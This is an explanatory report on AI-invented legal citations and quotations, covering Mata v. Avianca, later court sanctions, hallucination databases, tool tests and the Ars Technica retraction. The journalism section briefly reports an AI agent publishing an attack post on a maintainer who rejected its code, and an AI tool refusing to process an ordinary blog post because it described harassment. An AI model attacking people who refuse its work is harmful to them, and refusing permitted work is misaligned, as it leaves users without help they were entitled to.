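The experiments suggest which kinds of failure people will generalise from most, although none varied all the relevant features together. An error that no competent human would make should do more damage than an equally harmful one that people find understandable, as the parents' reactions to Dewey illustrate. The damage should also spread further if the public sees the system as typical of AI. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a company's scandal spreads to competitors more when the company is typical of its industry.

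An AI failure should also lower expectations of other AI systems more when there is no human to blame, though the evidence for this is less direct. People expected fewer errors from a new algorithm when a person would make the final decision. They also rated human experts lower for the experts' own mistakes, while their trust in the AI working alongside those experts hardly changed. Other experiments that Longoni and colleagues cite found that people feel less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, so they may forgive an AI system more readily but still expect the next one to fail.

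The New York brief fits the first two descriptions well. A competent lawyer doesn't invent a court decision by accident, and in 2023 ChatGPT was the chatbot most people had heard of. But lawyers had signed the brief, so readers could treat it as a story about careless lawyers. A lawyer who reads it that way has a reason to check every citation but little reason to stop using ChatGPT. Lawyers have more reason to avoid chatbots altogether if they think the brief shows how chatbots generally behave.

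## Mata v. Avianca and lawyers' use of AI since 2023

Readers could take the New York brief as evidence about chatbots or about careless lawyers. Judge Castel's sanctions order of 22 June 2023 concentrated on the lawyers and on what they did after their opponents challenged the brief.

### How the lawyers wrote the brief

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

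Steven Schwartz, who had about thirty years' experience but practised only in state courts, did the research. He wasn't admitted to the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before, but had heard of it from relatives and the press and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

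In his first prompt, Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT's answer supported that position but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether courts had rejected the argument. LoDuca read the draft for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

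Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases and listed seven of them. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel couldn't find the cases either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then filed excerpts of the supposed decisions with an affidavit that Schwartz had written. The excerpt from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into a complaint by another man refused a seat on an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. On 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's challenge, LoDuca and Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

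Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in the firm's database, but he looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched for it before the brief or only before the April affidavit. Either way, failing to find the case should have warned him, but he supposed it was unpublished or under appeal. Instructing lawyers to look up every case doesn't help if they disregard the result.

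### What the judge punished

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who files a document in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. Because Judge Castel, not Avianca, had raised the question of sanctions, precedent required a finding of bad faith, which sloppy research alone would not have established.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed the brief without any inquiry, sworn to an affidavit without knowing whether it was true, and lied about the vacation. Schwartz had kept quiet about the failed search, given conflicting accounts of when he began to doubt ChatGPT, and claimed that it had merely supplemented his research when it was his only source for the argument. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

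The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented decision. Castel didn't order any training because the firm had already arranged some. He also thought the lawyers were unlikely to do it again, partly because of the publicity. The case is widely retold as a story about ChatGPT inventing cases, but the lawyers were penalized for signing without checking and then covering up, which would have been just as wrong if a careless clerk had invented the cases.

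### Which rules cite the case

Many courts and firms adopted AI rules after June 2023, but that doesn't prove that *Mata* caused them. The clearest evidence of a link is in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, where the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, writes that the court appointed three judges to study the problem after *Mata* and other reports of invented citations (Elrod, 2026). The judges drafted a rule under which everyone filing a document would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Elrod dates the appointment to spring 2024, but the notice of the draft rule is from January that year, so the work must have begun before spring.

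*Mata* had helped to start the court's formal inquiry, but the court ended it without adopting a new rule. It received thirteen public comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required lawyers to file accurate information. The judges agreed and posted a reminder of that duty on the court's website.

In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida adopted a rule requiring everyone who signs a court filing, with or without a law licence, to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (*In re*, 2026). Signers already had to represent that they had read the document and believed there were good grounds for it, but the new wording leaves less room for argument. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. LawSites' *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) presents the change as a response to a large number of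 filings with invented citations.

The Florida judges cited the "demonstrated risks" of generative AI and the confusion caused by local courts, which had each set their own requirements over the previous months. They didn't mention *Mata*. Some local courts had required filers to disclose any use of AI. The state's Supreme Court prohibited such requirements, so Florida now regulates the accuracy of citations, not the tool used to produce them. The Fifth Circuit had come to much the same position. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, listed six steps for lawyers who use AI but based them on long-standing duties of competence and candour.

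The American Bar Association has told lawyers to be careful with both their AI prompts and the results, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Legal databases had to react within days, because Castel had attached the invented *Varghese* decision to the order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American databases, at first included the decision's full text as though it were law. They soon replaced the text with an image that users could not search or link to, and they now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented citations.

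By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Judges have thus kept retelling the story for three years, longer than most news reports could have. Most of these citations probably come from rulings on the same kind of misconduct. A judge who cites *Mata* when punishing a lawyer is applying a precedent, so the citation doesn't show that the case changed how anyone worked.

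The evidence that Mata had an effect is strongest for rules, though even there it is mixed. The case prompted judges to examine the problem of fake citations, but lawyers had a duty to file real ones before ChatGPT existed, and the main new rule came three years after the case, following many less famous failures.

### Surveys of lawyers' use

The State Bar of Texas found that the share of lawyers there using AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. In Britain, LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reported 94% adoption of generative AI among 543 legal professionals in mid-2026. LexisNexis sells AI research tools to lawyers, so it benefits if firms believe that all their competitors have already bought such tools. The 94% also counts people who use AI every day together with those who have tried it a few times, so it can't be compared directly with the Texas figures.

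The share of LexisNexis's respondents who were concerned about inaccurate or invented output also rose, from 57% at the beginning of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026. If the 94% and the 83% both describe the whole sample, at least 77% of respondents had adopted AI and were worried about its accuracy. Fear of hallucinations doesn't keep most of these lawyers from using AI, although it may limit what they use it for.

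The survey also suggests that worry affects which tools lawyers prefer. At the beginning of 2024, 65% felt more comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources, meaning a tool that searches real legal material and bases its answers on what it finds. The figure was 70% a year before the latest survey and 81% in the latest one. LexisNexis sells such tools, and few lawyers would tell a pollster that they preferred AI without legal sources. These biases probably inflate the figure for every year, but they explain the rise less well, unless the questions or the mix of respondents changed.

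This roughly matches the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which people generalised less from one system's failure to another system when they learned that the two had little in common. A lawyer can conclude from *Mata* that ChatGPT is the wrong tool and buy a better one. Coale (2026) recommends this in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*, comparing legal research on a general chatbot to eating soup with a fork. But tools grounded in legal sources still hallucinate, as UNC Law Library points out, and a lawyer who trusts one more may check it less. In 2025, lawyers in a Wyoming case cited eight non-existent decisions that came from their own firm's AI platform.

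LexisNexis didn't attribute any of these changes to *Mata*. Its respondents may have been reacting to other scandals, or to their own or their clients' experience, since 77% said AI was causing clients or the public to misread the law. Firms do at least think about their reputations. Bhavisa Patel of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland told LexisNexis that "no firm wants to be known for using AI badly".

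The surveys therefore rule out a collapse in use, but they can't show whether the case slowed the rise. LexisNexis's figures on worry begin only in 2024, so they don't show whether the case added to it. The publicity may have attracted some users, since Schwartz first heard of ChatGPT partly through the press.

### Failures at firms with AI policies

Ignorance was a plausible explanation in early 2023, but it is much less plausible for the large law firm Butler Snow, whose lawyers filed two motions with five false citations in May 2025. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes an email the firm sent all its lawyers in June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling. It warned that AI output can look perfectly researched and be wholly wrong. Lawyers needed written permission to use AI for research and had to check every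 result by traditional means. The timing suggests that *Mata* may have prompted the policy, but the passages Manasco quotes don't mention the case.

Matthew Reeves, a partner, broke the policy even though he knew about it. While revising two routine motions for Alabama's former prisons commissioner, he asked ChatGPT for cases to support points he already believed were right, and pasted them in without checking them. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions and would sign them, read the additions for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the group, approved one of the motions within about fifteen minutes without examining the citations. Lawyers for the prisoner suing the commissioner looked up the cases and couldn't find them.

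Lunsford's explanation shows why such a routine could seem safe. For years, he and Reeves had taken most of the citations they added from the team's earlier briefs, which courts had already seen. A junior lawyer could therefore skip checking a senior colleague's citations without anything going wrong. A citation from ChatGPT looked the same but did not come from a document that a court had seen. LoDuca had relied on Schwartz in a similar way.

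Reeves's earlier use of ChatGPT may also have made him less careful. He first asked it about diets, family trips and colleges for his son, then began using it for background research for work. Useful answers to such questions are weak evidence that a chatbot can recall court decisions. Butler Snow told the court that its lawyers had been "tempted by the convenience" of AI, and knowing more about hallucinations would not remove that temptation.

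Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for more invented citations. Its 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings made since April 2023 and found none. This is good evidence that the two motions were an isolated lapse, but it doesn't show that the team had been checking its citations. Cranford said he didn't typically check those his supervisors added, and the other filings may have been free of invented citations only because nobody had added any.

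Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing bodies. She also required them to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She spared the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions. She reasoned that the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* and similar fines had not worked, or there would not be so many later cases to cite. Those cases are limited evidence for this, because a list of sanctioned lawyers excludes anyone the fines deterred and also grows as more lawyers use AI. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether severe public sanctions are the right answer, given the need to treat lawyers fairly and encourage responsible use.

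Heavier penalties have continued, though not everywhere. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes the last two rulings in the table.

| Ruling | False material | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, June 2023 | Six invented decisions | $5,000, with letters to the client and the judges named |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Five false citations | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to licensing bodies |
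| *Fletcher*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit, early 2026 | Fake citations and misstatements of the record | $15,000 for each lawyer, plus the opponents' legal fees |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, Alabama, March 2026 | Invented citations and other false statements of law | Three-month suspension from the district's courts, removal from the case, over $47,000 in fees |

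The UIC librarians chose noteworthy cases, so the table doesn't show that the typical penalty has grown. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware issued sanctions of $3,000 against two lawyers over AI-generated authorities. Penalties also depend on more than honesty. The Butler Snow lawyers admitted the error on the next working day and were still removed from the case, while the lawyers in *Mata* defended invented decisions for weeks and paid a fine.

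*Fletcher* was an appeal against sanctions that a lower court had imposed on a lawyer and his firm for failing to investigate a client's claims. Heather Hersh, another lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief, which mostly cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. She first told the judges that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When they asked about AI directly, she admitted using it, but said she had done so only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges looked through the free databases she named, found none of the quotations and didn't believe her. Elrod wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility, and that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks.

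Elrod also observed that false quotations from real cases have become a common form of the problem. The memorable lesson of *Mata* is that a chatbot may cite a case that doesn't exist, which a lawyer can catch by looking up the case name. But a lawyer who checked only the names would have approved most of the *Fletcher* brief. Finding its errors required opening each case and looking for the quoted words, which takes far longer.

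Two months later, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, made the same kind of mistake. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of a company in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion contained false citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The opposing lawyers noticed, and on 18 April the partner in charge apologised to the judge with a three-page list of errors.

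Sullivan & Cromwell's precautions were stricter than Butler Snow's. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked whether they had done so, according to the letter quoted by Bar and Bench. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that the lawyers hadn't followed the AI rules and that the firm's ordinary citation check had also missed the errors. The firm reviewed its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

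Sullivan & Cromwell has not publicly explained why both safeguards failed. The lawyers may have had too little time because the motion was an emergency, but that is a guess. The reason is clearer at Butler Snow, where the policy required each lawyer to check but nothing in the process stopped an unchecked motion from reaching the court. Everyone who handled the motion could assume that somebody else had checked it. After the incident, the firm announced that someone would have to confirm every citation before filing.

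### What the sanctioned lawyers knew

More publicity might help if lawyers kept citing invented cases because they had never heard of *Mata*, but it probably wouldn't if they knew the risk and didn't check. For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), journalists at 404 Media started from a public database of such cases and collected the explanations that lawyers had given to courts. Some of the lawyers pleaded ignorance. One in California said he hadn't known that generative AI often invents sources, and one in New York said he "had no idea" such tools could fabricate cases. A lawyer in South Carolina admitted both haste and a naive understanding of the technology.

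More often, the lawyers blamed their assistants. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation machine said that a law clerk had drafted the filing with AI without telling him. Lawyers in Florida and Arizona said they had relied on people they had hired to write their briefs. A lawyer in that position could know *Mata* well and not think of it, because as far as they knew, no AI was involved. They would have caught the errors only by checking every citation, whoever supplied it.

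Others knew that AI output needed checking. Lawyers in Michigan said their strict verification routine broke down when their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline. A lawyer in Washington admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis to double-check its AI tool's citations. A lawyer in Louisiana tried to verify her citations with a Westlaw product, not realising that it also used AI and, by her account, could make the same mistake.

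These statements are poor evidence of what the lawyers had heard. Judges were deciding how to punish them, so they had reason to claim ignorance or blame a dishonest assistant rather than admit indifference. Castel rejected part of Schwartz's account because Schwartz had read Avianca's challenge and failed to find *Varghese* himself. A lawyer may also have heard of *Mata* but thought it concerned only ChatGPT, not Microsoft's Copilot or a Westlaw product.

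The best evidence that lawyers already knew the risk comes from Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell, which had written policies and training before the errors. Those cases show that warnings are not sufficient, but they can't show that warnings have no effect, because court records don't capture the times a lawyer remembers *Mata*, checks a citation and deletes it. Fortune (2025) argued both that lawyers had failed to heed the warning of *Mata* and that the cases were outliers among lawyers who use AI, and both claims can be true.

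Publicity can also be arbitrary. A lawyer in Hawaii fined $100 over one invented case told 404 Media that other lawyers there had been sanctioned without anyone noticing. A local news article had made this lawyer's case well known, and an opposing lawyer had brought it up in court the day before the interview. The consequences of being caught can last. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let one of the lawyers from the Wyoming case appear in his court because the lawyer hadn't shown that he had learned from his mistakes.

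The effect on checking in the rest of the profession remains unknown. LexisNexis's figures show that more lawyers worry about false output, but lawyers who worry may still not open and read each case. The Butler Snow team had received explicit warnings for almost two years, but its members still left the checking to one another.

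## Counting fabricated citations in court filings

When a court filing contains an invented citation, the judge often writes about it in a decision. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the French business school HEC Paris, has been collecting these decisions since April 2025. His AI Hallucination Cases database held 2,334 cases from around the world by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

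### What counts as a case

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. He makes an exception, which he describes as a judgement call, for some decisions where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Courts often infer that AI was involved from the false citations themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found that for 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

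Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. His database is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Referrals also depend on people knowing about the database, and he gave four or five interviews a week in its first six months.

The database leaves out errors that lawyers correct before filing, errors that nobody notices, and errors that judges handle without writing about them. It includes cases that ended with only a warning. In the United States, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025, according to *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). One entry from January 2026 goes beyond the stated criteria because the Kansas court had not established whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin reports that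 his own citation checker, which he promotes on the same page, found at least two.

UNC Law Library reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the big legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings about suspected hallucinations on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively. The three counts are fairly close, but they include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about.

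### A steep rise and a possible decline

Langham, writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted all the American cases in late July 2026. Vaquill counted those involving lawyers in mid-October.

| Year of the decision | All US cases (July count) | US cases involving a lawyer (October count) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026, up to the count | 668 | 361 |

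When the New York brief became news in 2023, the software developer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Langham likewise concludes from the growing count that lawyers have not heeded the warning.

The count is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. The share of Texas lawyers using AI only doubled between 2024 and 2026, so growth in users probably can't explain the whole rise. But existing users may have started drafting more of their filings with AI, and judges and opposing lawyers learned what to look for. Charlotin also had to find the 2023 and 2024 cases after the fact.

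The worldwide numbers started to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in less than eight weeks of the fourth. The counts for complete quarters also grow later, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. In late December 2025 the database held 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In October 2026, Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found 2,203 cases, of which 1,264 were from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, so late discoveries had raised the total for those years by almost a third.

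The third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first quarter's current count. That is possible, but Charlotin has also been adding cases more slowly. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six a day, or about 35 to 42 a week. Between 10 October and 23 November 2026 the total grew by about 24 a week. There may be fewer cases, or he may be spending less time looking for them, since he had also said that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

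Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking citations more, or judges may have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem. Courts rule weeks or months after a filing, so a decline in decisions reflects earlier filings.

### From a count to a rate

"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, supports this view. It compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucination with the roughly 40 million court cases begun since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Those court cases contain about 200 million separate filings, so the rate per filing is about one in 209,000.

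Langham and Clio both take their counts from Charlotin's database, and Langham's total of 1,240 is higher mainly because it is later. Clio mentions the Sullivan & Cromwell errors of April 2026, and the database had passed 1,000 American cases by June, so Clio's count probably dates from that spring. With Langham's total, the rate is about one in 32,000 court cases or one in 161,000 filings.

Neither figure is the error rate of filings written with AI because, as Clio acknowledges, the numerator leaves out errors that nobody caught and the denominator includes filings written without AI. Nobody knows how many errors went uncaught or how many filings were written without AI. The table below uses invented values for these two numbers, along with Langham's 1,240 cases and Clio's 200 million filings, and treats each case as one faulty filing.

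| Share of filings written with AI | Share of faulty filings that end up in the database | Faulty filings among those written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 161,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 16 |

The same count could therefore reflect an error that hardly any user will ever make or one that a regular user should expect within weeks. Charlotin may be right that the problem is small for the courts as a whole, because that depends on the share of all filings affected. The last column is the only one relevant to a lawyer deciding how carefully to check an AI draft.

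Fabricated citations can be a real burden on particular judges even when the overall rate is low. A judge in Laredo, Texas, whose court is among the busiest in the country, had to deal with a brief in which the only real case cited was one the opposing lawyers had supplied. The judge complained that the court had few resources to spare for finding AI errors, Bloomberg Government reports.

### Who appears in the data

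Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Of the 1,492 entries Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved experts, prosecutors or judges. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, found a similar majority in Britain, classing 64 of 100 entries as people or companies representing themselves, 18 as lawyers or their teams, and 18 as mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures can't establish which group makes more errors.

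The counts also don't establish that small law firms are more prone to fabricated citations. Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were lawyers practising alone and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. Small firms may well make more of these errors, since they have fewer people to check a draft and less money for legal databases. But Pfefferkorn also describes the American profession as dominated by small practices, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers who file documents in court.

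In the same sample, 56% of the faulty filings came from the plaintiff's side and 31% from the defence. Of the 34 cases that named an AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved a Westlaw product. These counts are weak evidence of which tool is safer, because far more people may use ChatGPT.

The chance of getting caught also differs between groups. Opposing lawyers often spot the false citations, according to Bloomberg Government. They have a financial reason to look, because some courts make the side that filed the citations pay for the time spent on them. A person without a lawyer who sues a company will usually face someone with the skill and the database subscription to check. When neither side has a lawyer, an invented case is more likely to go unnoticed unless the judge looks it up.

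### Testing the tools directly

Researchers can avoid undetected errors by giving an AI system a set of questions and checking every answer. *Hallucination Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested GPT-4 and three commercial research tools this way: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers registered their plan before running the test. The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, Demir reports, although companies had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

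*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors behind those rates as incorrect or misgrounded answers. These include answers that cite a real source which doesn't support them, so the rates don't mean that up to a third of the citations were invented. The results are also for older products, from when GPT-4 was a natural point of comparison.

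Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted invented citations. They gave eight successive versions of ChatGPT 92 prompts asking for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues looked them up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the reference.

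The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. It is therefore doubtful that better models explain any decline in errors through late 2025. The test can't rule out Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026, because it didn't cover the models OpenAI has released since. Among the models tested, newer ones also cited more cases per document, and less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

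The documents contained about eleven citations on average. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being hallucinated, a document with eleven would have a 53% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation. At 1.23% per citation, the chance would be 13%. The true figures are probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the same documents, but they are still far higher than one documented error in 161,000 filings. The difference must come from filings written without AI, lawyers who correct their drafts, and errors that courts never record, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

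*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests tools that search legal sources before answering, and is more recent than the Stanford test. Eight systems built by researchers answered 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Das and colleagues broke each answer into separate claims and compared these with the evidence. Between 8% and 48% of answers had at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The best system, which combined a keyword search with GPT-5, had a rate of 8% on the civil code and 20% on data protection.

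An unsupported claim may still be true, so Das and colleagues also calculated a stricter rate that counted only claims the evidence contradicted. For another GPT-5 system, this cut the rate on data protection from 36% to 5%. The stricter figures may be unreliable, however. On the civil code, the best system's strict rate was 17%, twice its ordinary rate, which should be impossible because every contradicted claim also counts as an ordinary hallucination. The systems tested were not commercial products, so the test can't show whether Lexis and Westlaw have improved since the Stanford study.

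### Real cases cited for the wrong point

In 933 (42%) of the 2,203 cases Demir examined, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. Some of those filings also contained invented cases.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen the AI tools of both Westlaw and Lexis misrepresent real cases. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, for example, such a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't say what the tool claims.

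*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of error with the check that catches it. A free lookup reveals an invented case. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision, reveals a case that a higher court has overturned. To find a misdescribed case, someone has to read it. Hicks also describes a new test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that dropped a good argument or conceded a point the client could have contested, errors that only a lawyer who knows the client's case would notice.

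Demir tested one possible cause of misdescribed cases using 5,314 multiple-choice questions. Each question contained a passage from a court opinion, and the task was to choose the cited case's holding, or legal conclusion, from several options. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar holding from another case and included "none of these" as an option. Six language models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. The result is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

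Software can find some of these subtler errors. Liu and colleagues planted false citations in excerpts from old appeal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to look for them. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed cases, but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, run in Anthropic's Claude Code software, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

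It is less certain that subtle errors are replacing invented cases. Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit called false quotations from real cases a common form of the problem, and Robert links to a November 2026 Law.com report suggesting a possible shift toward subtler errors. Demir's 42% is a total for all years, so it can't show a trend. If the shift is real, it would distort the database. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before ChatGPT, so a judge who notices such an error has less reason to suspect AI than one who finds a case that doesn't exist. The number of recorded cases could then fall even if AI produced as many false statements as before.

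### Whether anyone acts on the figures

In its February 2026 *Fletcher* ruling, the Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin's count of 239 American cases of AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings as evidence that the problem persisted. The count has no denominator, so it doesn't give an error rate. Examples of courts or law firms basing a decision on a measured error rate are harder to find. The Sixth Circuit's April 2026 warning that tools from trusted legal companies can still produce errors came in a case where a lawyer had admitted using one, Westlaw's CoCounsel.

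LexisNexis reported that lawyers increasingly prefer tools grounded in legal sources, and that preference is at least consistent with the tests. Demir compares the 17% to 33% hallucination rate for such tools with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models in separate research. But lawyers could just as easily have formed the preference from news stories about ChatGPT or from advertising.

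The American Bar Association's formal opinion of July 2024 states that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, as Vaquill notes. A tool's error rate could therefore affect the checking required, but the opinion sets no numerical standard.

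## Invented quotations and transcripts in journalism

Each news organisation writes its own AI rules, investigates its own staff and decides what to change. Journalists have no equivalent of the courts that sanction lawyers for invented citations. In two widely reported cases from early 2026, journalists who knew the risk of hallucination published quotations attributed to people who had never said them.

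### The Ars Technica retraction

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself. The account then published a post attacking him. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the dispute with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence doesn't appear in the blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and Shambaugh hadn't spoken to Ars Technica. He pointed out the false quotations himself.

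Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took full responsibility. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives his account. He was finishing the story in bed with a fever and wanted a tool to extract exact passages from the blog. He first tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but it refused to process the post because it described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ChatGPT returned a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into the story as direct quotation because he never compared it with the blog.

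Shambaugh suspected instead that an AI tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks such tools, and had made up the page's contents, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. That is hard to reconcile with Edwards's account, in which ChatGPT had the full text. On either account, checking the quotations against the blog would have exposed the error within a few minutes.

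404 Media reports that the story disappeared from the site the same day. Two days later Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, apologised to Shambaugh and to readers, and said a review of recent work had found no other problems. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that by the end of the month Edwards no longer worked at Ars Technica. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had played no part in the error.

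Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless the site labelled it clearly and presented it as a demonstration. The false quotations broke that rule. Edwards's original plan, to have a tool copy out Shambaugh's words, arguably would not have, because the tool would not have generated them.

The updated policy closes that gap. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes a clause that forbids using AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that the site attributes to a named source. The ban covers paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views as well as direct quotations. Reporters must take such material from interviews or documents they have reviewed themselves. Edwards's first step would now break the policy even if the tool had copied every word correctly.

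Courts have mostly required accuracy instead of banning AI from one step of the work, as Florida did with its rule on citations. A rule about accuracy depends on the writer doing the check that Edwards skipped. A ban prevents the error if the reporter obeys it, but an editor can't tell that from a finished draft. To enforce either kind of rule, the editor has to ask where each quotation came from.

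The failure almost certainly led to the new policy. On 27 February Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, closed a long thread of angry reader comments about the story and promised a public guide to the site's use of AI within weeks. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the site's reporters now check quotations more carefully.

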